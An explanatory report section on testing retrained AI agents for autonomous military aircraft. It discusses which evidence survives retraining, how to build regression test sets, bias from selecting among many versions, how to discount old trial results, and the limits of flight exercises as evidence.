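After engineers correct the simulator, they usually want to retrain the agent in it, which produces an untested network. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with conventional development, where a team can move from testing parts to testing the whole system without necessarily going back. The paper adds that repeated training runs differ for reasons that include random starting weights and the random order of the data.

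Not all the old evidence is lost. What survives depends on whether the evidence was about the agent or about something around it.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Drag, engine and structural measurements | Still valid |
| Tests of independent safety limits | Valid if they covered the commands the new agent can give |
| Match between simulator and flight | Valid for the conditions compared, but the new agent may leave them |
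| Coverage of the training data | Needs a new calculation if the data changed |
| Proofs about the network | Void until the team runs them again |
| Success rates and maps of performance boundaries | A guide to where to look, and weak evidence about the new rate |
| Opponents trained to beat the old agent | Useful as a repeat test, but the team needs a new opponent too |

How much of this testing a team can repeat depends on how often the software is updated. Search describes a team that trained a new type of network for the X-62A and flew it within six months. This was faster than others in the programme, where training could take years. Shield AI hopes that the Air Force will eventually fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day.

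Simulation can keep up with nightly software updates. One processor can make 28,800 one-second runs in eight hours. If the runs are drawn at random and none fails, they support a claim that the simulated failure rate is below about 1 in 9,600. After a month of nightly updates, most of the flight evidence would describe software no longer in use, because flight testing cannot keep up.

### Choosing which tests to repeat

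A regression set is a list of tests that a team repeats on each new version to check that nothing has got worse. It should start with every condition in which any earlier version failed, including those the developers believe are fixed. Pairs of points on either side of a performance boundary are also worth including, because small changes to the network's weights are most likely to change the outcome there. A small covering array adds some ordinary conditions.

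The team can find more candidates without flying by feeding observations recorded on earlier flights to both the old and new networks, then ranking the observations by how much the networks' actions differ. If the new network turns right where the old one turned left, the team simulates that moment and decides whether to fly it. This method can miss differences that are too small to rank highly but build up over hundreds of decisions. It also can't cover conditions that the new agent may fly into but the old one never recorded.

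A regression set is useful for catching known faults, but it gives a poor estimate of the failure rate because its points no longer serve as a random sample once developers use them to decide what to fix. Suppose an agent fails in 10 percent of conditions, and a fixed set of 100 random points reveals 10 failures. The developers retrain the agent until it passes at those 10 points, without improving it elsewhere. The agent now scores 100 percent on the set but still fails in nearly 10 percent of all conditions.

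Picking the best of many versions inflates the score even if nobody trains on the test set. Lockheed Martin ran this risk with its 13 dogfighting versions. A team that updates its agent every night for six months produces about 180 versions. If each had a true success rate of 90 percent and their results were independent, the best would score about 97 percent on the same 100 test points. Real versions resemble one another, so the effect would be smaller.

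The remedy is to keep two sets of test points. The developers can see the regression set. The government testers draw new random points for each version whose performance they want to estimate, and tell the developers only the total score until they have finished using those points. Any failed points can then join the regression set. In a competition between suppliers, secrecy also stops a supplier from tuning its software to the test points. New points are easy to produce in simulation but scarce in flight, so a team will want to reuse old ones there.

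### Counting old results at a discount

One way is to treat the old results as prior evidence and count each old trial as a fraction w of a new one. If the old version failed in f₀ of n₀ trials and the new one fails in f of n, an observer who had no opinion before either test estimates the failure rate as

(1 + wf₀ + f) / (2 + wn₀ + n)

Suppose the old version failed in 4 of 200 random intercepts and the retrained one fails in 2 of 40.

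| Weight w | The old results count as | Estimated failure rate | 95 percent sure that the rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 7.1% | 14.6% |
| 0.25 | 50 trials, 1 failure | 4.3% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 200 trials, 4 failures | 2.9% | 4.9% |

If the limit is 10 percent, the new version passes on the same 40 intercepts with a weight of 0.25 and fails with a weight of 0, so the team has to choose the weight before it sees the results. No formula gives the right value. The most useful guide is the record of earlier updates. If the failure rate often jumped after retraining, the weight should be close to zero.

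Another method uses the new results to help set the weight given to the old ones. The team starts with a 50 percent probability that the new version fails at about the old rate and a 50 percent probability that the old results are irrelevant. With 2 failures in 40, the probability that the old rate still applies rises to about 87 percent. With 10 failures in 40, it would drop to about 0.01 percent. This method is safer than a fixed weight because the old results count for almost nothing if the new version performs much worse.

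Both methods compare overall failure rates, but retraining can move a failure to different conditions without changing the rate. In the six-factor example, retraining might repair the failing cell and break the one next to it, where the sensor delay is in its middle third. The regression set would include the old cell, and the new agent would pass there. Forty new random trials would have about a 5 percent chance of reaching the new failing cell. The team would probably see no failures in either set and become more confident in the agent, although it was no better than before.

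### Exercises as evidence

The Air Force wants to use data from exercises such as Creech and Emerald Flag in fielding decisions, so the same question arises about what counts as evidence. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Experimental Operations Unit, told MeriTalk that his unit operates the aircraft outside a traditional test environment to learn and change things quickly.

There is a good case for exercises with operators, because every method of choosing test points depends on a list of factors, and the people who write the list can leave one out. A crew that has to arm and relaunch a jet quickly may find a problem that nobody thought to list. Operators can also discover that a requirement is wrong while it is still easy to change. An exercise is enough to answer some questions, such as how long refuelling takes away from the main base, or whether a pilot can send an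 instruction to a drone while flying a fighter.

The objection to using an exercise as a controlled test is that its planners choose conditions to train people and keep them safe, so several factors change together and the order of conditions is not random. Suppose two versions of an agent each succeed in 90 percent of easy intercepts and 50 percent of hard ones. If the old version flies 10 easy and 20 hard intercepts and the new one flies 20 easy and 10 hard, the old version will succeed in about 63 percent of its intercepts on average and the new one in about 77 percent, even though they are equally good.

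| | Easy intercepts | Hard intercepts | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 9 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 63% |
| New version | 18 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 77% |

The new version looks about 13 percentage points better only because its schedule was easier. Analysts can correct for this if someone recorded how hard each intercept was, but not for differences that nobody noticed, which are the kind that exercises are supposed to reveal.

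The objection is right about rates and comparisons, but it does not justify keeping the aircraft in controlled tests until the software is finished, because suppliers will keep changing it. A team can get most of the benefits of both an exercise and a controlled test by freezing the software during the exercise, recording its version and all its inputs, and defining failure in writing beforehand. Engineers can then recreate each surprise in simulation and change one factor at a time to find the cause. The rapid process at Creech would improve testing if it supplied such data earlier, but would weaken it if it replaced the controlled tests that follow. Even if 20 sorties without a failure are generously treated as random draws, they would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 14 percent, and only for the software version that flew them.
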